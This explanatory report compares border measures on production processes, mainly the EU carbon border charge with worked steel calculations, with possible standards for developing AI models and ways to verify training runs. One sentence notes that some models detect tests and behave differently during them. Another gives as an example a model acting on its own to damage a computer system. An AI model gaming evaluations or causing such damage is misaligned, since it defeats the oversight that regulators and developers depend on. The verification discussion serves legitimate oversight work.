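# Border measures on production processes as templates for exporting AI development standards

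## Product rules, process rules and enforcement at the border

A border measure is a ban, charge or condition that a government applies when a foreign product enters its market. Most border measures concern the product itself, such as whether a food is safe to eat or a plug fits the socket. A smaller group concerns how the producer made it. The European Union charges importers for the greenhouse gases that foreign steelworks and cement plants emit, and is about to ban goods from recently deforested land. The United States turns away goods it believes were made with forced labour in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. These laws let a government influence factories, farms and mines in countries where it has no authority.

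Governments that want safer artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty, because a company can develop a model under lax rules in one country and offer it in most others on the same day. A government could in principle use the same kind of border measure, admitting a foreign AI model only if the developer had trained, tested and guarded it as domestic law requires.

### Product standards and process standards

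A product standard is a rule about what a product is or does when it is sold, such as a limit of 90 parts per million of lead in a toy's paint. An inspector at the port can send a sample of the paint to a laboratory, and the result shows whether the toy complies, wherever it came from. A process standard is a rule about how the producer makes the product. If the law requires toy factories to pay a minimum wage and keep their fire exits unlocked, testing the toy can't show whether the factory complied.

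The line is not always sharp, since some processes leave traces in the product. Pesticide residue on an apple is evidence of how the farmer sprayed the orchard. But often the process leaves no trace. In July 2026 the United States barred goods from Hunan Aihua Group, one of China's largest makers of capacitors, the small components that store charge in electronic circuits. Officials believe the company buys chemical foil and other materials from Xinjiang (Freifeld, 2026, *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor*), but a capacitor containing that foil works like any other.

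A domestic regulator gets round this by going to the factory. A labour inspector can walk in unannounced, read the wage book, talk to the workers and fine the owner. In another country the same inspector has no right to enter or to fine anyone, and the government there may not want to help. China's government, for example, denies any abuses in Xinjiang. The regulator does control access to its own market, and it has power over the importer, who has an address and a bank account within reach of the courts. But the importer may know very little about how the goods were made. They may have come from a trader, who bought them from a mill, which mixed raw material from several mines. A border measure on production therefore requires someone to prove facts about a workplace they may never have seen.

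### The worry that production will move abroad

Suppose a law requiring decent wages and hours adds fifty cents to the cost of a five-euro toy. If only domestic factories have to follow it, shops will tend to buy the foreign toy, and manufacturers will be tempted to move. The country that passed the law then loses the jobs, and the bad working conditions continue somewhere else. An AI company could object similarly to a testing rule that delayed its model by two months while a foreign rival's model went on sale.

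In climate policy this worry is called carbon leakage, and it is the main official reason for the EU's carbon charge. The Council of the EU, in *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), describes the charge as a tool to prevent leakage and promote decarbonisation worldwide. Since 2005 the EU has run an emissions trading system, in which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To keep steel and cement makers from leaving, the EU gave them many of their allowances free, which also weakened their reason to cut emissions. Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the border charge was meant to replace those free allowances.

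It is uncertain how real the danger is. The climate news site Carbon Brief reported in its *Q&A* (2024) that there was essentially no evidence of carbon leakage so far, but added that heavy industry, with its free allowances, had not yet faced a strict carbon price. The lack of past leakage is therefore weak evidence about what would happen once companies had to pay in full.

Border measures have other motives besides preventing leakage. A measure that burdens foreign producers helps domestic ones, and critics of the carbon charge call it protectionism. Alfonso Medinilla, who works on climate at a European development policy centre, writes in *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) that developing countries often experience the charge and the EU's deforestation and corporate due diligence rules together as "a tightening web of external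 requirements". Forced labour bans also have a moral motive, because people do not want their money to pay for forced labour. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, gave both economic and moral reasons for welcoming the July bans, Freifeld reported. He said they strengthened the American economy against products of slave labour and showed Beijing that the United States would not look the other way.

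### Three laws

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen pay for the greenhouse gases released in making those goods. It became law in May 2023 and has applied in full since January 2026. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to add 417 more goods from January 2028, but both institutions must still formally adopt the deal (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

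The EU Deforestation Regulation, also from 2023, bars commodities such as soy, cocoa and palm oil, and many products made from them, if they come from recently deforested land. Sellers must trace them to the plot where they grew. Soy traders in Brazil and cocoa companies in Ghana are among those adapting to the tracing rules, according to Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026). The law has had several setbacks, and companies do not have to comply until 30 December 2026 (Euronews, *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in*, 2026).

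The third law is the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, signed by President Biden in December 2021 and now in force. Customs officers presume that any goods from Xinjiang, or from companies on an official list, were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The July additions expanded the list from 144 names to 187. In late October the government added the biotechnology company BGI Group and two affiliates, as The Chief reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. BGI denies the accusation.

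### The six working parts

Measures of this kind have the same six parts: a trigger, a duty-holder, a demand for evidence, a rule for missing evidence, a checker and a sanction.

The trigger is the event that makes the measure apply. For the carbon charge, it is the import of a listed good. *Carbon Border Adjustments*, a report from the US research institute Resources for the Future, points out that the list has to follow the product codes that customs services already use. It also explains that a charge on raw steel raises costs for domestic factories that make things from steel. If the list leaves out finished goods, the factories' customers may import those instead, with the high-carbon steel inside them. The 417 additional goods are largely a response to this problem, since they contain a lot of iron, steel or aluminium and have had only minor processing. The American law applies to any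 type of product with a link to Xinjiang or to a listed company, and a single input is enough to create that link.

The duty-holder is the person legally responsible for the evidence, usually the importer or the first seller. Lawmakers choose this person because they can enforce the law against them, though the producer has most of the facts. The importer must ask the producer for those facts or require them by contract, and a producer who refuses may lose the sale. Most of the pressure on a foreign factory comes through this commercial relationship.

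The carbon charge requires an emissions figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Under the deforestation law, the duty-holder files a due diligence statement declaring that they have collected the required information and found negligible risk. An importer contesting a forced-labour ban needs documents that show who made each input. Existing records seldom meet these requirements. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, collects detailed emissions data from American factories, but Resources for the Future notes that the figures are for whole facilities. A charge on products requires a figure for each product, so even a closely regulated producer would need to take new measurements.

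Border measures also need a rule for missing evidence. Under a carbon charge, the authority substitutes a standard figure, called a default value, for the real one. If it sets the default at the industry average, every producer dirtier than average does better by not reporting. A US Senate bill, the FAIR Act, would instead use the emissions of the worst-performing 1 percent of domestic producers, which gives almost everybody else a reason to report. The American forced-labour law is harsher. It applies a rebuttable presumption, which treats the goods as unlawful until the importer proves otherwise, so an importer who submits no evidence loses them. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a much higher standard than more likely than not, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains in *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026).

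Someone also has to check compliance. For the carbon charge, accredited outside verifiers do much of this work by examining a producer's data, and they can visit the plant. National authorities in the EU will enforce the deforestation law, and US Customs and Border Protection judges the evidence on forced labour. Customs officers can inspect the goods in a container, but they rely mainly on documents to establish what happened in the factory.

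The sanction is what happens to the goods or the duty-holder when production does not meet the standard. The carbon charge differs from the two bans because high-carbon steel may still enter if the importer pays, and fines apply only to those who do not pay or report. A foreign mill can therefore either cut its emissions or leave its customers to pay more. A ban removes that choice, but the producer can still sell the banned goods in another country.

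### How developers make and deliver an AI model

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are very large mathematical functions. A computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights, or parameters, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them.

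Developers set a model's weights in a training run. They collect an enormous quantity of text and other data and discard what they do not want. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre then process the rest. At each step the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After weeks or months the developer has a file of numbers, the weights. No engineer chose them individually, and nobody can simply read from them which documents were used. The file is also small for something so expensive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

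After the first training run, developers train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for responses that people or other models rate highly, and setting it problems whose solutions a computer can check. This stage turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant, and it can add or suppress abilities. Some developers skip the costly first run and start from weights another company has published. Some also train their model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation.

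Testing goes on during and after training. Testers ask the model questions or give it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record the results. A poor result is hard to interpret because a more skilful tester with better tools might have got a better result from the same model. Meanwhile, the company's staff may be using the model to write code or do research well before any customer sees it.

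Customers usually use a model whose weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, possibly in another country. Only the user's request and the model's reply travel over the internet, and the developer can alter or withdraw the model overnight. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. Neither route passes through customs, so a government would need another event to trigger enforcement, perhaps the first sale to a customer on its territory.

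### Four AI development standards

A rule that a chatbot must refuse to explain how to make nerve gas is a product standard, and a regulator can check it by asking the chatbot. An AI development standard is a process standard, a rule on how the company trains, tests, secures or uses a model before release. Four examples of such standards differ quite a lot in what an outsider could learn from the finished model.

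A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks or helping a novice grow a dangerous virus, before their own staff start using it. The deadline is this early because a model can cause harm inside the company, or thieves can steal it, long before the launch. A foreign regulator could repeat the tests on the released model and learn something about its abilities, but not whether the developer ran them in March, before the staff got access, or in June, a week before the launch. To find that out, the regulator would need the company's dated records or a witness.

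Securing the weights against theft is closer to keeping a fire exit unlocked, because a model gives the same answers however well it was guarded. The developer might limit how many people can copy the file, encrypt it, and watch for large transfers out of the data centre. A thief who gets the weights has the product of the whole training run, and can remove the safeguards with further training. For an open-weight model the rule matters only until publication, since anyone can download the weights after that.

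Filtering hazardous training data leaves a partial trace. If the developer removed detailed methods for making viruses more contagious before the training run, the model should do badly on expert questions about them. But a low score might also mean that the developer left the documents in and later trained the model to refuse such questions or answer them badly. A high score is ambiguous too, since a model may be able to answer some of the questions using ordinary biology. An inspector would learn more from the filtering software, its logs and a sample of the data.

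The last example is a duty to report serious incidents. A company might have to tell an authority within a fixed number of days that somebody had stolen its weights, or that a model acting on its own had damaged a computer system. This duty lasts as long as the company works with the model, so a single check when the model enters the market would not cover it. Compliance is also hard to verify, because a company that has filed no reports may have had no incidents or may have concealed them.

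## The EU carbon border charge

The EU's carbon charge, CBAM, is based on how many tonnes of greenhouse gas a foreign plant releases in making a tonne of steel, cement or fertiliser. The importer pays about the same price for these embedded emissions as European factories pay for theirs, less an amount reflecting the free allowances those factories still receive.

### From the foreign plant to the certificate

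The process starts with the customs code on the import declaration, which shows whether the goods are on the EU's list. Between October 2023 and June 2025 about 156 million tonnes of listed goods entered the EU, and 69 percent of that was iron and steel, according to the European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025).

A company that expects to import more than 50 tonnes of these goods in a year must first become an authorised CBAM declarant. The company applies to a national authority, which in most member states is the environmental agency that also runs emissions trading. Customs computers check for the authorisation when the goods arrive.

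The declarant then needs emissions figures from the plant for each product, not just a total for the site. Under the Commission's method, the plant's staff count the emissions from fuel and industrial processes up to the factory gate and divide them among the plant's products. They then add the emissions embedded in any listed input materials, so a mill that buys steel slabs and rolls them into sheet also needs figures from the slab maker. For steel, the method counts only direct emissions, which excludes those from the power station that supplies an electric furnace. The producer can upload its figures once to an EU registry for all its European customers to use.

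An importer needs an accredited verifier to use the plant's own figures, but not to use the EU's default values. The verifier checks the calculations, monitoring methods and supporting documents. According to Luxembourg's environment portal, the verifier normally visits each production site in person in the first full year, though a virtual visit is possible in some cases.

The declaration is due by 30 September of the year after import, so the first, covering 2026, is due in September 2027. The declarant surrenders one certificate with it for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Member states will start selling certificates in February 2027. For goods imported during 2026, the certificate price follows that year's auctions of EU allowances. It was €75.28 for the second quarter, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis reported in *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Once sales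 begin, declarants must hold certificates at the end of each quarter for at least half of the year's emissions so far, after free allocation.

The importer also faces the penalty if it surrenders too few certificates because a foreign plant or a verifier supplied wrong information. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025), which amended the law, allows the authority to reduce the penalty for minor or unintentional errors.

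### The charge on a tonne of steel

The number of certificates for a consignment follows from a short formula:

certificates = M × (E − F) − C

M is the mass of the goods in tonnes, and E is their embedded emissions per tonne. F is the free-allocation adjustment per tonne, and C is the credit for a carbon price paid abroad. The result can't fall below zero.

The adjustment F gives importers the equivalent of the free allowances that European steelmakers still get. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) defines it, for an importer using default values, as:

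F = CBAM factor × correction factor × benchmark

The CBAM factor is the share of free allocation that remains. It is 97.5 percent in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034. The correction factor scales down free allowances across all industries when their combined entitlement exceeds the supply. The example below sets it at 1, which means no reduction. The benchmark is an emissions level for each product, and for some steel processes it is the average for the cleanest 10 percent of European plants.

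For example, an importer might bring in a tonne of hot-rolled coil (wide steel sheet wound into a roll) from India in the second quarter of 2026. Its default value is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which a 10 percent mark-up for 2026 raises to 4.708, according to *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?* by the consultancy GreenSutra. The benchmark for coil made from blast-furnace steel is 1.370. If the Indian default is based on this production route, F is 0.975 × 1.370, or 1.336 tonnes. The importer then has to cover the remaining 3.372 tonnes, which costs €254 at €75.28 a tonne.

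That charge is very large relative to the product's price. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* reported that a shipload of Indian coil was sold to an Italian buyer in December 2025 at about €430 a tonne, delivered. Using default values, it put the charge at €270 a tonne, which matches the calculation above at a carbon price of about €80.

Suppose instead that a verifier confirms the mill's real emissions at 2.0 tonnes, an invented figure. With verified data, F also has to reflect the mill's actual processes and inputs. The benchmark for the rolling step alone is 0.044. If the mill uses 1.03 tonnes of crude steel for each tonne of coil, and that steel has the blast-furnace benchmark of 1.288, the total is 0.044 + 1.03 × 1.288, or 1.371. Multiplying by 0.975 gives about 1.336 again. The importer pays for 0.664 tonnes, which costs €50.

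| Per tonne of hot-rolled coil | Default value | Verified at 3.0 t | Verified at 2.0 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted (t) | 4.708 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Free-allocation adjustment (t) | 1.336 | 1.336 | 1.336 |
| Emissions to pay for (t) | 3.372 | 1.664 | 0.664 |
| Charge at €75.28 | €254 | €125 | €50 |

Importers who spoke to the trade press before the rules took effect expected a similar gap. They estimated costs of €30 to €60 a tonne for coil from cleaner Asian mills and close to €300 a tonne when default values applied, according to EUROMETAL's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn*.

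The 97.5 percent factor for 2026 multiplies the benchmark, not the importer's emissions, as GreenSutra points out in *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*. If importers paid for only 2.5 percent of their emissions, the charge on the verified coil would be less than €4. A mill exactly at the benchmark pays for that share, but a dirtier mill also pays the full price, from the first year, for every tonne above the benchmark. As the factor falls, the charge covers more of the emissions below the benchmark. In 2034 the mill with 2.0 tonnes would pay for all of them, about €151 at the 2026 price.

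The benchmark also depends on how the mill made the steel. For hot-rolled coil, it is 1.370 for the blast furnace, 0.481 for iron ore reduced with natural gas and 0.072 for melted scrap. The Commission added the 0.481 benchmark because, under the blast-furnace benchmark, importers of gas-based steel would have owed nothing in the first years while importers of scrap-based steel would have had to pay, even though scrap-based steel has lower emissions.

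The last term in the formula, C, prevents double charging. If the Indian mill had already paid a carbon price at home equal to €10 per tonne of coil, the €50 charge would fall to €40. An importer who uses default emissions can claim this credit only by using the Commission's standard carbon price for the country, if there is one. During the trial phase, importers had trouble getting evidence of what producers had paid. The Commission planned to adopt the detailed rules in early 2026, but the list of legislation on its page *CBAM legislation and guidance* did not include them in August.

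### How the EU sets default values

Default values vary by product and country. For hot-rolled coil, the software vendor AutoCBAM lists values before the mark-up of 4.28 tonnes for India, 3.19 for China, 2.43 for Türkiye and 2.12 for South Korea.

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, produced the first set of default values from a model based on public data. European steelmakers thought the values too low, particularly for China, and importers thought them too high. The Commission then used figures importers had reported during the trial phase. Where it had more than 30 data points for a product from one country, it took the 90th percentile, the level that nine in ten of the reported values did not exceed. This figure replaced the model's value only if it was higher and the country supplied more than 3 percent of imports, according to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default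 values act clarifies revision logic*.

The mark-up raises this figure by 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028, with a lower rate for fertilisers. For Indian coil, the result is 4.71 tonnes in 2026, 5.14 in 2027 and 5.56 in 2028. The Commission explains the mark-up in the preamble to the regulation on default values, which a Norwegian legal database reproduces (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621*, 2025). The mark-up is meant to keep the dirtiest plants in a country from benefiting from the national average. The Commission could not easily check data from individual foreign plants, so it based the mark-up on how far European plants deviate from the European average.

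A default this high makes real data valuable even to a fairly dirty producer. The mill in the table that emits 3.0 tonnes is at more than twice the benchmark, yet verification saves its customer €129 on each tonne of coil. On an order of 1,000 tonnes, the €129,000 saved would pay for a good deal of measuring and a site visit. On an order of 60 tonnes, the saving is under €8,000, and the importer may decide to pay the default. The saving goes first to the importer, so the mill benefits only if it can charge more or win more orders. Less money is at stake for some products. A guide from the research institute IISD (2026) put the 2026 cost of default values for one type of Vietnamese flat steel at €87 to €150 a tonne.

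A plant that emits more than the default can still withhold its data, and its customers will then pay for less than it emits. A high default also fails to bring out real data if the rules for using that data are too hard to meet, as happened with electricity. The default for imported power assumes that it came from fossil fuels, which gave exporters of cleaner power a strong reason to show their true emissions. But the conditions were very difficult to satisfy, as the Commission acknowledged when it proposed to relax them in December 2025.

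Some of the default values were also wrong. The Commission's staff made copying mistakes as they rushed to prepare the tables to apply from 1 January 2026. Values for several types of Taiwanese steel were incorrect. Some values for Albania, Zambia, Zimbabwe and other countries were missing, so importers had to use a general fallback that was as high or higher. Some entries gave no production route or the wrong one, which made the free-allocation adjustment impossible to calculate. A correcting regulation of July 2026 applied retroactively (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740*, 2026), and the Commission published the corrected tables on 10 August. No importer had yet paid on the wrong figures, because certificate sales had not begun, but companies had been using those figures to price contracts for seven months. Van Bael & Bellis expect a full revision in 2027.

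### Data quality in the trial phase

From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers had to report embedded emissions every quarter but paid nothing. They gave actual values for 8 percent of imports in the first quarter, 46 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 53 percent in the second quarter of 2025. For consignments above 1,000 tonnes, the share was between 25 and 31 percent in the first three quarters and at least 90 percent afterwards. Large buyers have more influence over their suppliers, and their shipments account for most of the emissions.

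The timing of the improvement suggests that a rule change contributed more than the guidance and outreach the Commission credits. For the first three quarters, up to June 2024, importers could use default values freely. After that, they had to show that they had tried and failed to get actual values. The share of actual values jumped in the next quarter, even though importers did not yet owe any money.

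The trial phase is good evidence that large importers can get emissions figures from foreign suppliers when the law requires it, but weak evidence that those figures are accurate. No outside verifier had to check them, and an "actual" value was only one that the importer said came from the plant. Producers also had little reason to understate their emissions while the charge was zero. A preliminary Commission analysis suggests that the proportion of outliers, values far outside the normal range, may have fallen by more than half. That would be consistent with better measurement, but producers may instead have learned which numbers looked normal.

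Producers were slower to deal with the EU directly. The registry opened to foreign plants at the end of December 2024, and a year later only 78 operators had signed up.

### The 50-tonne exemption

In 2024 about 200,000 companies imported goods on the list. Many of them bought small amounts, such as a few boxes of screws, and the paperwork was out of proportion to the emissions. The original law exempted only consignments worth up to €150.

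The 2025 amendments replaced this with a threshold of 50 tonnes per importer per year. The threshold applies to the combined weight of steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement, but not to electricity or hydrogen. The Commission expected about 18,000 importers to remain subject to the charge, which means roughly nine in ten are exempt. The charge still covers at least 99 percent of the embedded emissions because a small number of companies import nearly all of the goods.

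An importer who goes over the threshold owes the charge on the whole year's imports, including the first 50 tonnes. Splitting a large order into small consignments does not avoid the charge, because the threshold applies to the annual total. An importer might still try to divide the imports among several companies. Each year the Commission must check trade patterns, including signs of such evasion, and recalculate the threshold that would keep 99 percent of emissions covered. It changes the threshold if the result differs from the current one by more than 15 tonnes.

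The exemption also reduces the work for authorities, who have fewer declarations to review and can concentrate on the large ones. It helps verifiers less because they check plants, not importers, and a plant that supplies one large European customer still needs a visit even if all its small customers are exempt.

### The shortage of verifiers

Verification has several layers. Each country has an accreditation body that tests whether verification companies are competent. The company then sends its staff to the foreign plant. The accreditation layer was not ready when the charge began in 2026.

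Van Bael & Bellis found that in early July all but four EU member states had agreed to offer accreditation, but only about half of those were ready to take applications. By 7 October, 18 of the 24 bodies that had agreed, including Norway's among the 24, were accepting applications, according to GreenSutra's *Which National Accreditation Bodies accept CBAM applications?* Croatia, Czechia, Hungary, Norway, Romania and Slovenia were still not ready. Cyprus, Estonia, Ireland and Malta did not offer the service.

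Verification companies from outside the EU had fewer places to apply for accreditation. As of July, seven member states had agreed to accredit them, but only Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden were accepting their applications. The Dutch accreditation body had an agreement with its Turkish counterpart, and the Swedish body had one with Ukraine's. These agreements could matter a lot, because Ukraine and Türkiye were the two largest exporters of listed goods to the EU by weight.

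The Commission published its guidance for verifiers only in August, and verifiers could access the EU registry from 1 September (The Brussels Times, *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*, 2026). Even large firms were accredited late. The German testing company TÜV SÜD received its accreditation on 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). A week later, the British steel certifier CARES announced that it had obtained its own through the Dutch accreditation body (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026).

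The handful of newly accredited firms have until September 2027 to check data for 2026. Their number of customers is uncertain, but large for so few firms. By mid-December 2025, 5,902 importers had applied to become authorised declarants, about a third of the number the Commission expected to need the status. Importers who applied by the end of March 2026 could keep importing while they waited for a decision.

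The shortage of verifiers undermines the logic of the high default value. A clean mill that can't find a verifier in time looks the same to the authorities as a dirty mill that has decided not to report, and the importer pays €254 a tonne for both. The Commission expected verifiers to be scarce in 2026 and gave this as one reason for starting the mark-up at 10 percent. But for Indian coil the mark-up adds only about €32 to the charge, and most of the penalty comes from the default value itself.

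### False figures and the December 2025 proposal

High defaults also give producers a reason to cheat. A steel company with an efficient new furnace and a dirty old one could label coil from the old furnace as coming from the new one, which may reduce its customer's charge by €100 a tonne or more. A customs officer can't tell the two coils apart. A verifier who visits the new furnace may correctly confirm its emissions without learning which coils went to Europe.

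During the trial phase, national authorities, customs services and companies told the Commission that the law had too few safeguards against false emissions figures. The Commission responded in December 2025 with a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Delivorias explains in *CBAM extension to downstream products*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the proposal would let an authority reviewing a declaration demand evidence that the goods came from the plant named in it. The proposal would also require more detail about the composition of some goods and allow the Commission to attach extra conditions to the use of actual emissions figures for products and countries with a high risk of abuse.

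The default value for South Korean coil is half the Indian one, so a trader could gain by rearranging a supply chain to qualify goods for the lower value. The proposal also adds such artificial adjustments to the list of forbidden practices. During the negotiations, lawmakers considered letting the Commission temporarily apply another country's default values if it suspected this kind of evasion.

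None of these checks would stop a company from sending coil from its new furnace to Europe and coil from its old one elsewhere. The EU calls this diversion "resource shuffling", and it can happen even when every figure in the declaration is correct. One version of the text would have given the Commission power to act against "harmful" cases. That power would be hard to use, because the authority would have to object to where goods are sent even though they are as clean as declared.

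The proposal also allowed the Commission to remove a product from the list temporarily, even retroactively, if the charge caused severe harm through unforeseen effects on prices. In February 2026 groups representing investors in clean steel, hydrogen and fertilisers asked for this power to be dropped, arguing that it put investment in cleaner production at risk. Foreign steel mills also have less reason to spend money on new furnaces if the charge might disappear when prices rise.

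The provisional deal of 1 December 2026 keeps a conditional form of the brake (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). It adds 417 products, more than twice the 180 the Commission had proposed. Until the deal takes effect, authorities must handle false figures under the existing law.

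## Measuring and verifying how an AI model was developed

The carbon charge relies on a unit of measurement and on qualified verifiers. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant emits it, and tonnes from different furnaces can be added together. Accredited verifiers are scarce, but they use a common method. An authority that wanted to judge foreign AI models by how their developers trained, tested and guarded them would need substitutes for both the unit and the verifiers.

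### Computing power as a unit

The closest thing AI has to a tonne of carbon is the amount of arithmetic in a training run. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The computation used to train a model can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of additions and multiplications, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 arises because a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses roughly 17 billion per token.

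Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which an inspector can check against the data centre's capacity. If the centre has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should take about 69 days. If the electricity records show the chips under heavy load for 140 days, the developer has to explain the other 71. The study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this kind of accounting, with sensors attached to the equipment so that inspectors need not rely on the developer's own figures.

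The formula works less well for the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones, so much of the arithmetic goes into producing attempts. This stage can change a model a great deal. The Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor, and the two differ mainly in this later training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

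A bigger problem is that computing power measures the size of a training run, not the care taken over it. A developer who filtered the data, tested early and locked up the weights may use as much computing power as one who did none of this. The measure is more like the weight of a steel coil than the emissions from making it. It can still serve as a trigger for extra duties, as it does in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks.

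Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what regulators worry about, but they are not a consistent measure either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had better surrounding software.

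### Records behind the four standards

Without a common unit, an authority would have to check each development standard against its own records.

A developer that tests a model before its staff use it will have a file of results, a note of which version was tested, and an access log showing when staff could first use the model. Some of this paperwork already exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. The developer holds nearly all these records and could backdate them, but this becomes much harder if it has to send a regulator a hash of the results and the weights on the day of the test. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

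Testing the finished model can't replace these dated records. Tests might not show the model's abilities reliably, because some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

Testing a finished model cannot show how its weights were secured, so a verifier needs access lists, encryption settings, network logs and reports from people hired to try to steal the weights. The developer has most of these records, and a cloud company may have some if the developer rents its servers. An administrator with enough privileges can alter a log, so a copy held by someone else is more reliable. An outside team that tries to steal the weights can learn a lot about security that week but much less about security at other times.

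A developer that filters its training data can show an inspector the filter software, a list of the removed documents and the remaining dataset. All of these can be genuine and still mislead, since the developer could have trained the model on a different dataset. The inspector also needs evidence that the weights were trained on the dataset shown. Tests of the finished model can help, though their results could have other explanations.

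For incident reports, omission is a bigger worry than forgery. The evidence is in security alerts, internal messages and employees' memories. Outsiders, such as the owner of a computer system that a model damaged, sometimes have part of it. Whistleblowers matter more for this duty than for the other three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes as a verification mechanism in their own right. But if a company's monitoring misses an incident, there may be no record or witness of it.

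### Signed logs and re-running part of the training

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out a way to check a developer's account of a training run, starting with a log. Training software already saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Under the proposal, the software also calculates fingerprints of the weights, the program code and the data used since the last checkpoint. The developer signs these and immediately lodges them with an outside body. An auditor can later ask for any checkpoint and see whether its fingerprint matches the one lodged.

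The fingerprints take up almost no space, but the checkpoints are large. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint that allows training to resume might take up about 14 terabytes, so 200 of them would fill nearly 3 petabytes. A company that can afford to train such a model can afford to store that. The signed log proves that nobody has changed the record since the developer filed it, but the record could still have been false when it was filed.

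To test for that, the auditor picks a stretch of training at random. The developer hands over the checkpoint from the start of the stretch, along with the code and data. The auditor reruns that stretch on trusted machines and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint in the log. If they match, the claimed data and code lead from the first checkpoint to the second.

The auditor can check the run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose the log divides the run into 1,000 equal stretches and the developer has falsified 50 of them. The chance that 60 random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, and the checks use 6 percent of the original computation. If only one stretch is false, the same 60 checks have a 6 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore likely to miss a short burst of training on forbidden material, even though it is good at detecting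 more extensive falsification.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also hard, because chips round numbers and different chips may add them in a different order, so the results of two honest runs drift apart. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide within that tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed that extra precision and a record of rounding decisions can remove the drift. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. But their largest model had 117 million parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many.

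### Proofs about training data

Re-running a stretch of training requires a lot of computing power, so researchers have looked for ways to check the data that require less. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. An auditor with a checkpoint can measure how well the model predicts the data that the developer says it was trained on just before that checkpoint. If the usual advantage is missing, the developer probably used different data. The method caught a wide range of attempted forgeries in experiments on small language models.

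This shows that the claimed data was present. A filtering rule requires evidence that other data was absent, which is harder to get. The auditor has to account for the entire training run, because the developer could have used the forbidden documents in any part left unexplained. Somebody also has to search the declared dataset for hazardous material, perhaps by running their own filter on the developer's premises.

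Cryptography offers a stricter proof. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) applies this method to training. For an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, proving a single training step took at least 15 minutes, and a large language model needs many thousands of much bigger steps.

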